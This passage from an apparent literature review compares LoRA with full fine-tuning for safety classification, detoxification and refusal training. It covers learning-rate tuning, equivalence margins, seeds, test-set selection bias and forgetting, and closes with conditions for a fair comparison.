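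The comparison used two models of 400 million weights with the same pretraining data and number of layers. One is an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right as GPT-2 does. Each training run made one pass over about 29,000 prompts, and most combinations of model and method were run with 15 random seeds. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

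Alderete and colleagues used an equivalence test, because a noisy experiment can miss a real difference between two methods. Before training, they chose two percentage points as the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They counted two methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2 points.

| Model | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning (90% interval) |
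|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Decoder with a classification layer | conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) |
| Decoder that writes its verdict | conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) |
| Encoder | tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

The conventional learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, based on Biderman and colleagues' advice that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. At these rates, full fine-tuning was ahead in all three comparisons, but the intervals crossed the two-point margin, so the equivalence test was inconclusive.

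Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and picked the best on separate validation prompts. The best rate for each method was a quarter of its conventional rate. The ten-to-one ratio was right, but both rates had been too high, and this hurt LoRA far more. On the validation prompts, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best one, compared with 0.2 points for full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Alderete and colleagues multiplied the LoRA update by 16, while Biderman and colleagues had multiplied it by 2, so the same rate could move the weights further.

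With tuned rates and 15 new runs of each method, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with a 90% interval from 0.00 to 0.75. The two methods were equivalent by the margin fixed in advance, and would still have been equivalent with a margin of one point. This result covers only the encoder and prompts from the same collection as the training data. Alderete and colleagues did not search for the decoder's best rates, although halving the rate for one of its LoRA versions raised accuracy by 1.67 points.

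Changing what the model learned to write had a larger effect than the choice of method. At the conventional rates, LoRA improved by 4.0 points and matched full fine-tuning when the decoder also learned to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that the training text affected toxicity more than the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning.

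### Settings that can decide the result

Comparing methods at a shared learning rate can make either one look worse than it is. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), full fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00005 solved 20.4% of a set of test problems, while a rank-32 LoRA at the same rate solved 4.8%. At four times that rate, two LoRA runs solved 17.4% and 17.8%. With only the shared rate tested, LoRA would have seemed barely able to learn the task. Curth and colleagues used a high shared rate, which made full fine-tuning look hopeless instead.

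LoRA's rank and placement also matter. In programming, raising the rank from 16 to 256 improved LoRA's score by 14 points after the same number of passes over the training data. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less when attached only to the attention matrices than when attached only to the feed-forward matrices. Results from a rank-8 LoRA on queries and values, such as Zhang and colleagues' toxic module, may therefore not hold for LoRA in general. Researchers who vary the rank also need to account for the multiplier on the update. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried two ways of setting it and got about the same accuracy on the new tasks, but much more forgetting with one of them.

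Whether full fine-tuning or LoRA ranks higher can depend on how long the models are trained before they are compared. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks. After two passes, the fully fine-tuned model scored higher on the old abilities than the three LoRAs, with 66.0% against 64.9% to 65.3%. After six passes it scored lower than all three, with 62.1% against 62.9% to 65.7%.

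The stopping rule can change the size of a gap without changing which method wins. In the programming experiment, the rank-256 LoRA leads by 12 points on old abilities if both methods stop after four passes. If each method stops at its best programming score instead, which is after four passes for LoRA and eight for full fine-tuning, the lead grows to 18.5 points. Wang and colleagues also used different stopping rules for adapters and full fine-tuning.

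Random seeds matter most when a method is unstable. At the conventional rate, one of Alderete and colleagues' LoRA encoders scored 77.7%. A team that trained each method once and got that run would have reported a gap of about seven points, more than three times the average. Lowering the rate also cut LoRA's standard deviation across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

Choosing settings on the test data is a subtler problem, because it favours whichever method's results vary more. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, running each of several methods 20 times. They saved the model repeatedly during training and picked the best version twice, once on separate validation examples and once on the test examples.

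| Method | Picked on separate examples | Picked on the test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Adapter | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| LoRA | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| Prefix tuning | 57.8% | 67.2% |

Selecting models on the test examples raised prefix tuning's score by more than nine points and full fine-tuning's by 0.3. Several earlier papers on adapters and soft prompts had selected models this way. Chen and colleagues used separate examples for selection and ran 10 to 20 seeds on 12 tasks. They found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning by about eight points on average when a task had fewer than 1,000 training examples, and lost by 0.7 to 1.9 points when it had more. They attribute LoRA's advantage on the smaller tasks to overfitting by full fine-tuning. Refusal training often uses about 1,000 examples, so LoRA may have the advantage there too.

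Alderete and colleagues nearly ran into the same problem. In an early search, they compared learning rates for LoRA on the test prompts, and choosing the best one seemed to gain between 1.04 and 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best of several rates on those prompts could gain 1.03 points by luck alone, and moved the search to the validation prompts. A detoxification study would make the equivalent mistake if it chose the steering strength or the number of passes on the prompts used to measure final toxicity.

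### Gentler full fine-tuning

If fully fine-tuned models forget mainly because researchers train them too hard, a lower learning rate might protect a model as well as freezing its weights does. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested this on new skills rather than detoxification. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and measured older abilities, such as writing code, following instructions and general knowledge. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the older abilities, averaged over three seeds. On Llama-3.1-8B, different settings produced a larger gain on the new task than an earlier team's baseline, with almost no forgetting.

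Joshi and colleagues propose adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities (negative if the model forgets) and choosing the settings with the highest total. Alternatively, researchers can set the largest loss of old abilities they would accept and choose the settings with the biggest gain within that limit. Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates by performance on the new task alone. Their fully trained programming models and some of their LoRAs might have forgotten less at a lower rate.

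A lower learning rate doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of reasoning training on Qwen3-14B-Base lowered the model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5% at 0.00001. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) reports that, on a language-labelling task, the lowest of three rates prevented severe forgetting but also kept the model from learning the task. That rate, 0.0001, was still high for full fine-tuning, so a longer run at a much lower rate might have done better.

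Early stopping did not help in programming, but it did on the broad mixture, where full fine-tuning scored best on nearly every measure after two passes. The closest evidence on refusals comes from Xie and colleagues, who found that ten examples were enough to make most answers safe, while reasoning kept declining as hundreds more were added.

Mixing training data has also given inconsistent results. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model lost 16.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after training on several new tasks in sequence, and 14.3 points after training on all of them together. However, mixing new tasks with each other is different from adding examples of the old abilities. Mou and colleagues did add ordinary instructions to their refusal data, which restored Llama's exam score but hardly improved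 Qwen's mathematics.

A lower learning rate therefore looks like the most promising of the three remedies. But Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, not with LoRA. No one has tested whether full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate would match an equally carefully tuned LoRA on toxicity or refusals.

### Conditions for a fair detoxification comparison

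- Both methods start from the same model and train on the same text, so that only the trainable weights differ.
- Each method gets its own search for a learning rate, with equal effort and a range wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. The search counts lost ability as well as reduced toxicity.
- LoRA's rank, placement and multiplier are part of its search, or at least appear in the paper.
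- Researchers save and test several versions during each run, then compare damage at matched toxicity.
- They choose all settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. If a classifier filtered the training text, a different one also scores the output.
- They repeat every run with several seeds. To call two methods equal, they fix a margin beforehand for both toxicity and damage.
- They measure damage with perplexity on non-toxic human text and with capability tests, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
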